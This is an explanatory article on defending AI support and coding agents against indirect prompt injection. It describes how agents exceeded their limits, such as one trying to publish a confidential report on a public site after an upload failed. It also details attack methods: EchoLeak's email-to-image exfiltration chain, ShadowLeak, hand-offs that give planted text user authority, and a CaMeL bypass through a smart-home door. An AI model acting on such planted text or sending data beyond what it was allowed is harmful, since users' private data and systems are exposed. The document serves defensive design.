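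Banning these flows would make the assistant useless, because it has to take an order number from a ticket to find a parcel, and a helpful reply usually repeats something from the order. Instead, the harness should check a value more strictly the more damage that value could do. A wrong number in a lookup may only waste a call, but a wrong address in an email can expose somebody's purchases.

A reviewer can easily miss a problem with an action's parameters. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' results. Anthropic explains that if the user never named a particular job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent got the job's identifier from a query or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation because hiding the results keeps planted text away from the classifier.

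### "Do what the ticket asks"

If the employee types "do what the ticket asks", a check that compares the email with her instruction will find no mismatch, because she told the assistant to follow the ticket.

If she has read the ticket, her message is shorthand for the request in it, including the new address. Her message is then an endorsement, a deliberate decision to treat data from an untrusted source as fit for a trusted use. It covers only the text she read, so it doesn't include a message the customer adds after she reads the ticket but before the assistant opens it, or an attachment she never opened. She also can't endorse more than her job allows. If the shop requires staff to confirm a new address before using it, that requirement still applies.

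If she hasn't read the ticket, she didn't know it contained an address, so she can't have made a decision about it. Most plausibly, she wanted the assistant to do what staff ordinarily do for customers who write in, which would include looking up a delivery date but not sending an order history to an unfamiliar address.

A more exact limit, from an online discussion between the software developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends this rule to developers in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

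Under this rule, the assistant may do for the ticket's author only what the author could do herself. A logged-in customer can already see her own orders, so emailing them to the address on her account gives her nothing new. But the author may be a stranger who typed the customer's name into a form and can't see any orders. The assistant could send the orders to the address on the account, or write to that address and ask the customer to confirm the new one.

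A rule that sends data only to the address on the account works only while that address is correct. SC Media's *After the identity fix*, a commentary by the engineer Nik Kale, gives an invented example in which a user asks an agent to summarise a PDF. Hidden instructions in the PDF lead the agent to change a customer's email address to the attacker's and trigger a password reset, and every call passes validation. The rule would then send data to the attacker, so the shop has to protect address changes at least as carefully as it protects emails.

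### Why a model can't reliably separate data from instructions

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) is an early account of indirect prompt injection. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that an attacker would type into the model directly. Greshake and colleagues showed that someone without access to the model could place instructions in a web page or email that the model was likely to retrieve later. They demonstrated this on Bing's chat service, code-completion tools and applications they built themselves.

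"Not What You've Signed Up For" (Greshake et al., 2023) argues that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, so processing untrusted text can resemble running untrusted code. An attacker may only need to state a goal, because a capable model can work out the steps.

David C contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the values separately, so the database engine never interprets a value as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text before it. Developers can label the data and train the model to give it less weight, but this only makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the data. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully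 preventable, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy".

Role labels have less effect inside a model than one might expect, according to measurements by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped each passage of ordinary web text in the labels for five roles in turn, including the user's message and a tool's output. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to identify the role. Because the wording was the same under every label, the probe could learn only what the labels did to the activations.

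The researchers next applied the probe to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, and looked at the passages where the model had reasoned before answering. With the correct labels, the probe gave these passages an average probability of 85% of being the model's own reasoning. The average was 83% with no labels and 85% when the researchers labelled the whole conversation as the user's words, so the style of the text outweighed the label.

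This confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% at the lowest measured level of confusion to 70% at the highest.

A ticket is a request to the shop, so it can resemble a user's message even if its author wasn't trying to imitate one. The probes need access to a model's internals, though, and the exact figures may not apply to closed commercial models.

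### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's internal data. Copilot is an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. An outsider sends the employee an email. When the employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question about her work, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. The data then crosses several boundaries.

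| Boundary | What crosses it | Why the safeguard fails |
|---|---|---|
| From outside the company into the prompt | The stranger's email | The filter for planted instructions misses an email that reads like normal business correspondence |
| From data to instruction | The email's request to pick out sensitive details | The model doesn't reliably separate the two |
| From internal documents into the answer | The details, as part of a web address | The filter for external links doesn't recognise the format |
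| From the answer to the attacker's server | The same details, when the employee's software automatically loads the address as an image | The list of permitted sites includes a Microsoft service that fetches other addresses |

The email supplied an instruction and a parameter (the attacker's address), and the internal details were the content. The employee didn't have to click on anything.

Copilot couldn't send emails by itself, so requiring approval for every email would not have prevented the leak. The leak happened when the employee's software displayed an answer. A harness that only reviews tool calls could miss this, because the searches would look like normal work and displaying an answer isn't usually a tool call.

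Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, and the flaw became public in June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack on customers.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of someone weaponising prompt injection to take data from a production AI system. This claim seems too strong, because the known leak was the researchers' own demonstration and similar demonstrations existed before it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw found in the same product in February 2024. That attack also began with an email and retrieved data from the user's inbox, but the user had to click a link to send the data out, and EchoLeak's main advance was removing that step.

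A related attack called ShadowLeak worked on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. The outbound request came from the service's servers, not the user's computer, so a company that monitored only its own machines might have had no record of the leak.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Vendors usually repair such flaws by closing the route through which the data leaves. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that this doesn't protect users who combine tools themselves. He names three abilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and external communication that could carry data out. His claim is that

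private data ∧ untrusted content ∧ external communication ⇒ an attacker can easily steal the data.

The sign ∧ means "and". The abilities can come from different tools or from a single server. At the time, GitHub's MCP server could read public issues, which anyone could have written, read private code, and create pull requests that could leak that code. Willison advises users to avoid the combination entirely because he doesn't trust products that claim to detect the attacks.

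Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea. It gives developers three properties of an agent:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If each property counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, an agent may work without supervision only if

A + B + C ≤ 2

within a session. If the task needs all three and can't continue in a fresh session, the agent needs supervision, by human approval or some other reliable check.

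| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Type of claim | A combination that makes data theft easy | A design limit meant to prevent the worst results of prompt injection |
| What the agent can reach | Private data | Private data or any sensitive system |
| What the agent can do | Communicate externally | Communicate externally or change something |
| Where the abilities count together | In the user's whole set of tools | In one session |
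| If a task needs all three | Avoid the combination | Supervise the agent |

Suppose the shop removes the assistant's email tool but lets the assistant change orders. A ticket could still lead the assistant to redirect somebody's parcel. No data leaves through the assistant, so the trifecta doesn't cover this case. The Rule of Two does, because the assistant reads untrusted tickets, has access to the order system and can change it. In *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025) says the trifecta covers only data theft, and he praises Meta for including changes of state in the Rule of Two.

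He also objected to Meta's diagram, which originally marked every pair of properties as "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes any system that matters, so an agent without it could write only to places like an isolated test environment. Meta then changed "safe" to "lower risk".

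Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule consistent, but someone still has to decide which systems matter. An address book might look unimportant until another program uses it to look up where to send invoices.

The remaining pairs also have gaps. An agent with A and B can't act externally, but it can mislead its user. A ticket might cause the assistant to report that the customer has already proved her identity, and the employee might then send the order history. An agent with B and C reads only trusted sources, but it can still make mistakes or exceed its task. Meta acknowledges that the rule isn't enough to handle agent mistakes, excessive privileges or misinformation in an agent's answers.

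The session limit is another weakness, because an agent might save a note from an untrusted ticket and act on it weeks later, as in Chu's hypothetical refund case. The later session appears to have only B and C unless the developer counts the agent's own memory as an untrustworthy input. Meta does allow an agent to change configuration within a session. For example, it can browse the web without private data, then lose the ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems. That loss must be permanent because text from the web is still in the prompt.

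The support assistant has all three properties. It has to read tickets and needs order data to answer them, so the shop would most naturally limit where it can send email. Meta treats an agent that can email only trusted recipients as satisfying the rule. But a customer can be both a permitted recipient and an untrusted author. She could file a ticket asking for her neighbour's order history, and the email would go to a permitted address. The harness therefore also has to check that the order history belongs to the account whose address it is using.

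Both approaches assume that filters won't reliably stop prompt injection. Willison cites a study by researchers including members of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. This supports limiting what an agent can do after an attack succeeds, and being cautious about tests that use a fixed set of attacks.

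### A leak without an attacker

An agent may try to send data out even when nobody has planted text for it to read. Anthropic describes an agent that tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an internal upload failed. Anthropic says auto mode denied the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

The user presumably wanted others to be able to read the report, and the public site would have achieved that. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the error message mentioned the site. The agent chose the destination, and the problem was that the report's contents would have left the company.

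Neither the trifecta nor the Rule of Two would clearly have ruled this out, because the agent had private data and could communicate externally, but the account includes no untrusted content. Anthropic describes another case in which an agent prepared a command to publish a script on a similar site in order to share it for debugging. The script might have been harmless, but the user might have considered it confidential and had not said it could be public.

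The shop could have the same problem if a customer asked for her order history, the shop's mail account failed, and the assistant posted the history to a public page for her to download. Anyone else who found the page could download it too. A check on the content and its destination would catch this whether the idea to post it came from a ticket, an error message or the model itself.

### How text gains rank at a hand-off

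Even if a model respects every label, the harness can attach the wrong one. Messages differ in rank, meaning how much authority their role gives them. In the usual order,

tool result < user message < system instruction.

Suppose the support assistant reads the customer's ticket as a tool result and asks a separate mail agent to send her order history to the new address. The harness starts the mail agent with this request as its user message. The ticket isn't in the mail agent's context, so the request appears to come directly from its user.

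He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, call this instruction privilege escalation. If r₀(c) is the rank of some text c when it first enters the system, and rₖ(c) is its rank after k hand-offs, the text has gained rank when

rₖ(c) > r₀(c).

In one of their tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused a dangerous request it had read in a file, but a second agent running the same model carried out the request after receiving it as a user message. Labels therefore influence models, although Ye and colleagues found that style can override them. Better training on labels would not solve this problem, because the mail agent already treats its user message as a user message.

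Text can also gain authority without a second agent. Some harnesses store a long-term goal or scheduled task and later return it to the same agent as a user message. If the agent based the goal on a ticket, the ticket's request comes back with the user's authority.

Anthropic runs its classifier when an agent delegates a task, while the classifier can still detect that the agent, not the user, chose it. After the handoff, the task looks fully authorised. Anthropic checks again when the results come back, in case something the second agent read has redirected it. A harness could also keep a label attached to the customer's words as they pass between agents.

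### The Trajectory Labs test

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test how well recent coding agents resist indirect prompt injection. The test used the latest public versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as of 17 July 2026. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios 10 times each and did not share them with Anthropic. An attack counted as successful if it would have led, in real use, to an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

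| Models and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0 of 720 |
| Anthropic's latest models, permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex Full Access | 19.03% |

Anthropic doesn't say whether the 720 attempts were for each model or for all three together. They were probably for each, since 72 scenarios run 10 times make 720, and the two Codex percentages correspond to 42 and 137 successes out of 720.

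The Claude models resisted almost every attack even without auto mode, so the test reveals little about how much auto mode adds. Automatic review made a larger difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, cutting its rate by about two-thirds. The remaining 5.83% could still matter to the shop, because an attacker can file many tickets. If each ticket had an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n tickets succeeded would be

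1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each ticket carries an independent attempt that succeeds with probability p = 0.0583, the chance of at least one success passes 50% at 12 tickets. Real attempts aren't independent, and the rate for these scenarios may not apply to a shop.

If all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, at the 95% confidence level. But 10 runs of one scenario are likely to turn out alike. Counting only the 72 scenarios raises the limit to about 4%, and that limit applies only to attacks of the kind tested.

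Trajectory Labs gave both products the same browser connection, which it had built itself, so it did not test the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser extensions. Anthropic therefore describes the results as measuring the underlying models, not every protection a user might have. This matters for the comparison because the OpenAI models did worse on tasks that required a browser.

Trajectory Labs also optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models in the results. The models in the results faced attacks that had not been adapted to them, but a determined attacker would adapt the attacks to the target. The attacks might transfer better to other Claude models because they are related to Opus 4.7, or worse because Anthropic may have trained them against similar attacks. Anthropic notes that the results could differ with the new version of Auto-review,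 which OpenAI released shortly before Anthropic published them.

A newer test by He and colleagues, from August, was much less favourable to automatic review. They tried to achieve 13 harmful goals, such as stealing credentials and deleting a database, in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code with automatic review on. Three existing attack methods achieved none of the goals while the text remained a tool result. When a hand-off turned the text into a user message, the attacks achieved all 13 in all three products.

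The August test used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 instead of the July models, so we can't tell from it how the July models would have done. But it does show that resistance to text in a tool result may not last through a hand-off. In one case, Codex's reviewer rated an action as high-risk but allowed it because "the user explicitly approved this exact action", when the approval was actually a message from another agent.

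## Tracking where data came from and blocking unsafe flows

A separate record of where text came from would have shown Codex's reviewer that the "user's" approval came from another agent. Information-flow control keeps such a record. The harness labels each piece of data, works out labels for anything derived from it, and checks the labels before running a tool call. The model may still follow a planted instruction, but the check doesn't depend on the model detecting the attack.

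*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, links recent designs for tracking data and blocking unsafe flows to Denning's 1976 work on flows between security classes. Agents need labels for both integrity, which is how far a system can trust a piece of data, and confidentiality, which is who may read it.

### The low-water-mark rule

Biba's low-water-mark rule, from 1977, deals with integrity. It gives a level to every subject (an active program) and every object (a file or record). If il(s) is the level of subject s and il(o) is the level of object o, then after s reads o, its level becomes

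il′(s) = min(il(s), il(o)).

The subject may write to an object only if

il(o) ≤ il(s).

A trusted program that reads an untrusted file therefore becomes untrusted. It can still write to untrusted files, but no longer to trusted ones. When one program starts another, the new program's level can't be higher than the first program's.

Suppose some text passes along a chain of objects o₁, o₂, …, oₙ₊₁, with a subject reading each object before it writes to the next. Whatever reads o₁ drops to that object's level or lower, so it can write only to an o₂ at that level or lower. The same holds at each later step, which gives

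il(oₙ₊₁) ≤ il(o₁).

However many programs handle the text, it can't end up somewhere more trusted than where it started.

In Chu's case of the planted refund instruction, the agent's note would be untrusted because the PDF was. Reading the note six weeks later would make the new session untrusted too, if the harness had stored the label with the note. The condition on starting programs would also stop an assistant that has read a ticket from passing the request to a mail agent that runs as trusted.

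The drawback is that a subject's level never rises again. A program that reads one untrusted file can lose the right to change the records it exists to maintain, and it has to restart to regain it.

### The support assistant under both labels

Integrity labels don't protect private data by themselves, because a trusted program can still send it to the wrong person. A confidentiality label can list the permitted readers. When a program combines two pieces of data, only people allowed to read both may read the result. In an example from Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, if A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, the readers of a text that draws on both are

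{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

The harness lets an agent send the text only if every recipient is in that set.

Suppose the employee asks the shop's assistant to email the record of order 1182 to a customer at the new address in the customer's ticket. The shop treats tickets as untrusted and requires a trusted caller for `send_email`.

| Step | Assistant's integrity | Who may read what it holds | Result |
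|---|---|---|---|
| Receives the employee's request | Trusted | Anyone | Continues |
| Reads the ticket | Untrusted | Staff and the address on the account | Continues |
| Looks up order 1182 | Untrusted | Staff and the address on the account | Continues |
| Calls `send_email` with the new address | Untrusted | Staff and the address on the account | The harness refuses |

The call fails both checks. The assistant is untrusted, and the new address isn't a permitted reader.

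The employee now calls the number in the customer's account and confirms the address with her. This is an endorsement, because the employee has decided to treat one value from the ticket as trustworthy. The assistant has still read the rest of the ticket, so under the plain rule the employee has to give the confirmed address to a fresh session, which passes the integrity check.

Sending the email also requires declassification, which means someone with the authority has to add the new address to the readers in the order's confidentiality label. Endorsing the address doesn't by itself justify this, because the courier's address may be genuine even though the courier has no right to a customer's order history.

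### CaMeL

Starting a new session for every confirmed address would be tedious. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, which avoids this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains how it works. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text when the program calls it. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. The two-model split comes from a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023.

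For the employee's request, the program might look like this:

```python
ticket = search_tickets(number=57)
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the new email address", ticket)
order = get_order(1182)
send_email(to=address, body=order)
```

The ticket can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program before anything opened the ticket. If the ticket also contains a demand for a refund, the quarantined model may repeat the demand, but the program has no step that issues refunds.

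The ticket can still determine the value of `address`, so the interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Before a tool call, it runs a policy, a Python function that checks those records. The shop's policy could reject any recipient taken from a ticket. CaMeL protects the sequence of steps by design, but it protects values only where someone has written a policy that covers them.

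Other researchers' tests show that CaMeL gives strong protection, but with drawbacks that vary by task. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports results on the Slack part of AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the data agents read. The Slack part pairs 21 tasks with 5 attacks, and CaMeL resisted all 105 combinations even with its policies switched off. ELBA, the paper's own system, also resisted all of them without policies, so the attacks may have been too weak to show what either design adds.

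*Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports a broader test on seven agents. CaMeL blocked 99.3% of the attacks, compared with 93.2% for a rule-based version of the paper's own system. But CaMeL's utility, a measure of how much legitimate work still succeeds, was only 31.0%. It was zero on the agents for GitHub, shopping and everyday tasks, because the planner couldn't turn those tasks into a complete data-flow plan. Agent-Sentry competes with CaMeL, so its developers had little reason to optimize CaMeL's performance, but the explanation for the zeros is plausible. The employee's usual request, "deal with the open tickets", is also hard to plan fully in advance, because what to do about a ticket depends on its contents.

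CaMeL also requires developers to document each tool's return format, because its planner has to write the code that handles a tool's output before that output exists. An ordinary agent can look at the output and work out the format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found this documentation necessary for reasonable utility but describes it as a modest, one-time job.

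### FIDES

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, lets the plan change as results arrive. Costa and colleagues put the labels inside the ordinary agent loop:

1. A tool returns a result with labels, which can differ from field to field.
2. If a field is less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
3. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool, query a quarantined model about it, or open it. Opening it makes the conversation untrusted.
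4. Before each call, the loop checks the label of the decision to make the call and the label of each argument.

If the loop derives a value z from x and y, then

label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y),

where ⊔ takes the more restrictive label on each count. The result is untrusted if either input is, and its readers are those permitted for both.

The separate labels in the fourth step make the assistant much more useful. The shop can require that both the decision to send an email and the choice of recipient be trusted, while letting the body draw on untrusted text. The assistant can then email a customer a summary of her ticket at the address on her account, in the same session. Text in the ticket might still cause the quarantined model to write an empty or false summary.

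If the labels are correct, FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, meaning that secret data doesn't flow directly to places where an outsider could read it. Data can still leak indirectly. If the assistant emails the courier only when an order contains medicine, the courier can learn something about the order just by receiving an email, even one that doesn't mention the order. Preventing such leaks would require banning nearly all outbound calls after the agent reads anything private, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

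A test of FIDES used GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 tasks and 36 attack goals. Against an unprotected agent, 152 attacks succeeded. Hiding data in variables reduced this to 21, and adding the policy checks reduced it to zero. Adding only the policy checks to the unprotected agent also reduced it to zero. These counts exclude some attacks that AgentDojo scores as successful, including those that changed only the wording of an answer, so a false summary of a ticket would not have counted.

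The checks had a large effect on honest work. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES recovered part of the loss, except on travel tasks, where GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, the travel figure rose from 41% to 68%. Some of the remaining failures were by design, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the checks are meant to prevent.

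FIDES had an advantage in the test that it wouldn't have in a real shop. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, whereas a shop has to guess which fields attackers will use. FIDES is also slower than a basic agent, because each query to the quarantined model adds a turn and its designers haven't optimised it for speed.

### SEAgent

Ji and colleagues proposed SEAgent, a mandatory access control system, in January 2026. It leaves planning to the agent and checks the path that information takes. For each round, from a user's request to the final answer, it builds a graph whose nodes are users, agents, tools and databases, with an arrow for each call, result or message.

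Every tool has five attributes: what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, whether its output is trustworthy, and whether its output is personal. When an agent calls a tool, SEAgent compares the graph and the attributes with a list of policies. A simple policy for the shop could be:

```
Goal deny
Path tool:$A -> * -> tool:$B
Rule A.integrity=="UNFILTERED" AND B.sensitivity=="HIGH"
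```

If the shop labels `search_tickets` as unfiltered and `update_order` as highly sensitive, this policy blocks every change to an order once the assistant has read a ticket in the same round. The star stands for anything between the two tools, so the policy still applies if the request passes through another agent. This works much like the low-water-mark rule, except that tracking starts over each round. When a new round needs earlier results, a memory component restores them together with their arrows.

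A policy can also allow the call or have the system ask the user. If no policy matches, the call goes ahead. SEAgent's guarantee therefore covers only patterns that someone has written into a policy, and only if the attributes are correct.

Ji and colleagues used four kinds of policy, with attributes that a language model proposed and people corrected. No attack succeeded on AgentDojo or InjecAgent, two benchmarks of planted instructions. Against an unprotected agent, 39.14% of the AgentDojo attacks had succeeded.

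A different benchmark, API-Bank, measured SEAgent's ordinary usefulness on 214 tasks. With the memory component off, SEAgent's tool-calling accuracy was about 4 points higher than the unprotected agent's on tasks with one tool, 8 points lower with two, and 4 points higher with three or more. With memory on, its average accuracy was 68.29%, against 72.97% for the unprotected agent. It also used about a third more tokens, and the time for a single-tool task rose from 1.83 to 5.79 seconds. In a separate test with several agents, SEAgent used 32% to 39% fewer tokens than the baseline, but the test ran without attributes or enforcement, so it is little evidence of how much overhead the policies add.

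The attacks and the usefulness scores come from different benchmarks, so the zero on AgentDojo doesn't show how many of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks the same policies would block. The results for FIDES suggest they could block quite a few, since paying a bill described in a file requires data to flow from untrusted text to a sensitive tool.

### When almost everything becomes untrusted

Agents read constantly, so under a coarse rule nearly every session ends up untrusted. This can badly affect ordinary work, as when the basic agent dropped from 93.3% to 20.0% on Slack tasks.

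One response is to use finer labels. The shop could mark an order's dispatch date as trusted and its delivery note as untrusted, so reading the date doesn't lower the assistant's trust level. Another is to let the quarantined side do more. In ELBA, a sub-agent may keep calling tools after it reads untrusted data, subject to label checks, whereas the original pattern gives it no tools.

FIDES can also restrict the form of the quarantined model's answer, such as by accepting only yes or no when the assistant asks whether a ticket requests a change of address. A stranger who controls the answer controls only one bit, which is too little to contain an instruction. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy could accept such an answer for consequential actions, but their AgentDojo tests didn't include this feature. Even a one-bit answer can still do harm, since a false yes to "does this customer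 qualify for a refund?" costs money.

Labels may also reduce task completion less than the usual comparisons suggest. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that researchers usually compare a labelled agent working alone with an unprotected agent that can act freely. In practice, the unprotected agent would have to stop for approval before each consequential call. When they ran the agents on OpenAI's o3-mini and counted only the AgentDojo tasks finished without any approval, the order reversed. The basic agent completed 24.3%, the same agent with labels 35.5%, and FIDES 50.1%.

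Their own planner, Prudentia, completed 59.1%. It builds on FIDES but gives the planning model the labels and policies, so the model can avoid opening a variable when that would block a later step. On a set of browser tasks, such as posting a comment or upvoting a post, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. None of those tasks required the agent to decide anything based on untrusted text, so they are the easiest kind for this approach.

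Finer labels can miss influence that coarse ones would catch. Cai and Wen (2026) argue in *Ghost in the Agent* that untrusted data influences an agent when the agent paraphrases it, lets it sway a decision, or remembers it in a later session. Their system, NeuroTaint, found far more of these connections than FIDES did on their own benchmark of 400 scenarios. NeuroTaint works offline, so it can help an investigator reconstruct a leak but can't block the email that causes it.

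### Who writes the labels and policies

Someone has to decide that a ticket is untrusted, that a courier may read an address, and that `send_email` needs a trusted recipient. CaMeL's policies can express detailed conditions because each one is a Python function. But *SPA* (2026), which describes a system for agents that work across many queries, points out that individually written policies protect the system only if each one is correct and complete, whereas a single rule about label order applies to every tool in the same way.

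SEAgent raised two false alarms on API-Bank. In both cases, the agent had consulted Wikipedia before trying to record health data or register an appointment. Ji and colleagues say that labelling the Wikipedia tool as trusted would have prevented these alarms. But anyone can edit most of Wikipedia, and that label would also have let through an instruction planted in an article.

SEAgent's sample policy against data theft stops the agent from emailing anyone after it has read highly sensitive personal data. If the shop labeled its order records as highly sensitive personal data, the assistant could no longer email customers about their own orders. SEAgent can match a recipient against a fixed pattern, such as the courier's domain, but the shop needs to compare the recipient with the order's account.

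Some labels can come from existing records. Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients, though they note that someone may have shared it more widely. A shop could take an order's readers from the customer's account. It would still have to write policies for each tool, but it could start with the few that send data out or change orders.

### Correct labels on unwanted actions

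A label records where data came from, but it doesn't show whether anyone wants the agent's action. When Anthropic's agent tried to delete the "old branches", the user's request was genuine and the list of branches came from the project's own server. An integrity check would have allowed the deletion if both had been labeled as trusted, because the labels wouldn't have shown which branches the user meant.

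FIDES produced a milder example in one of AgentDojo's banking tasks. The user asked the agent to change a password if there was a suspicious transaction. The transaction's subject line was untrusted, so FIDES hid it in a variable, which the agent never opened. The agent judged the transaction suspicious from the amount alone, though a large payment might have been rent, and changed the password. The benchmark scored this as a success, and the policy correctly allowed the change because the amount and date were trusted.

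Kolluri and colleagues accept this limit. They say information-flow control can replace human approval as a defence against attacks, but not as a check for hallucinations or misread requests. A shop that wants to prevent those errors also needs other controls, such as a cap on refunds.

### Endorsement

Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to give his daughter access to the front door and said that her ID was in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. But an attacker had added text with a different ID to the message, and the quarantined model extracted that one. The door system then granted access to the attacker.

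Ji and colleagues present this attack as a way around CaMeL. A policy that rejects IDs from untrusted messages would have kept the stranger out, but it would also have blocked the owner's honest request to let the daughter in, because he had told the agent to take the ID from a message. Letting in only the daughter requires someone or something to establish which ID is hers, and the labels don't contain that information.

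The low-water-mark rule has the same limit because it only takes minimums of trust levels. An address that starts in an untrusted ticket can never become trusted under the rule, so any increase in trust has to come from a decision made outside it. A person doesn't always have to make that decision.

| Basis for endorsing a value | Example in the shop | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A person's check | The employee confirms the new address by phone | She endorses text she hasn't read |
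| An existing record | The harness finds the address on the customer's account | An attacker has already changed the account |
| A restricted answer | The quarantined model can answer only yes or no | A false yes triggers a costly action |
| A detector | A filter finds no planted instruction in the ticket | The attacker has adapted the wording to the filter |

Costa and colleagues mention detectors as one way to relabel an untrusted document as trusted, but warn that relying on them can weaken the guarantee. If a detector misses one attack in a hundred, every later check will treat that attack's text as trusted.

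An endorsement can also replace many separate approvals. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten tasks, each requiring a consequential call. A person has to approve all ten calls if the agent opens the email without an endorsement, but endorsing the email first lets the agent make them without asking. With OpenAI's o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 human decisions on AgentDojo, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, because it chooses between these options and plans better. It completed 73.2% of the tasks, compared with 75.7% for FIDES. The count of human decisions is based on the assumption that a person would approve the right calls and stop the wrong ones.

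Endorsing a whole email covers every line in it, including any that an attacker added. Kolluri and colleagues didn't offer a similar blanket option for declassification, because whether private data may go somewhere depends too much on the situation. Whether to trust a long email from a stranger arguably does too. The shop can narrow the decision by having the employee endorse only the new address, which leaves the rest of the ticket untrusted.

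## What an approval must cover to be valid

An employee who phones a customer and then endorses the customer's new address knows what she is deciding. Most approvals are less deliberate. The harness pauses the assistant and shows the employee a dialog box, and she clicks "Allow".

An approval is valid if the person giving it is entitled to permit the action and decided on that action as the harness will carry it out. The approval prompt should therefore show every fact that could change a careful person's answer, and those facts must still be true when the action runs.

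### What a click can miss

Suppose an approval box reads "Resolve the problem with order 1182?" The employee clicks Allow, expecting the assistant to correct a wrong house number, but it cancels and refunds the order. She approved a goal, and the assistant then chose how to achieve it. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, treats this as the basic mistake, because an approval should cover one exact effect. The box has to name the operation and its target, for example "change the delivery address of order 1182 to 14 Mill Lane". It should also describe the effect in ordinary words, since a tool called `get_order` might also save an address.

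Even with the right action and target, the assistant can send the wrong data. If the request is "Email the courier about order 1182", the email might contain everything the customer has ever bought, so the employee needs to see the message and its attachments. UT Austin's sample request, to publish a make-up quiz for one student, refers to the questions by their hash, a short string computed from the data that in practice changes whenever the data does. Comparing hashes can prove that the published questions are the ones in the request, but the approver can't read the questions from a hash, so she also needs a way to open them.

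An approval must also cover the credential the assistant will use. When the assistant used the contractor's administrator key to correct an address, the operation, target and data all matched what the employee wanted, but she had no authority to grant administrator access. The approval box should describe the credential without revealing its secret value. If the service refuses that credential, the approval should end so that the assistant can't apply it to a key with more access.

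The request must also show the source of any value whose origin the employee might mistake. For example, she may assume that the address on an email comes from the customer's account when it comes from a stranger's ticket. Had she known, she would have phoned the customer first. UT Austin's sample has no field for the source, so the shop would have to add one. The harness should fill it in from its own provenance record, because a planted instruction could make the model describe the address as the customer's usual one.

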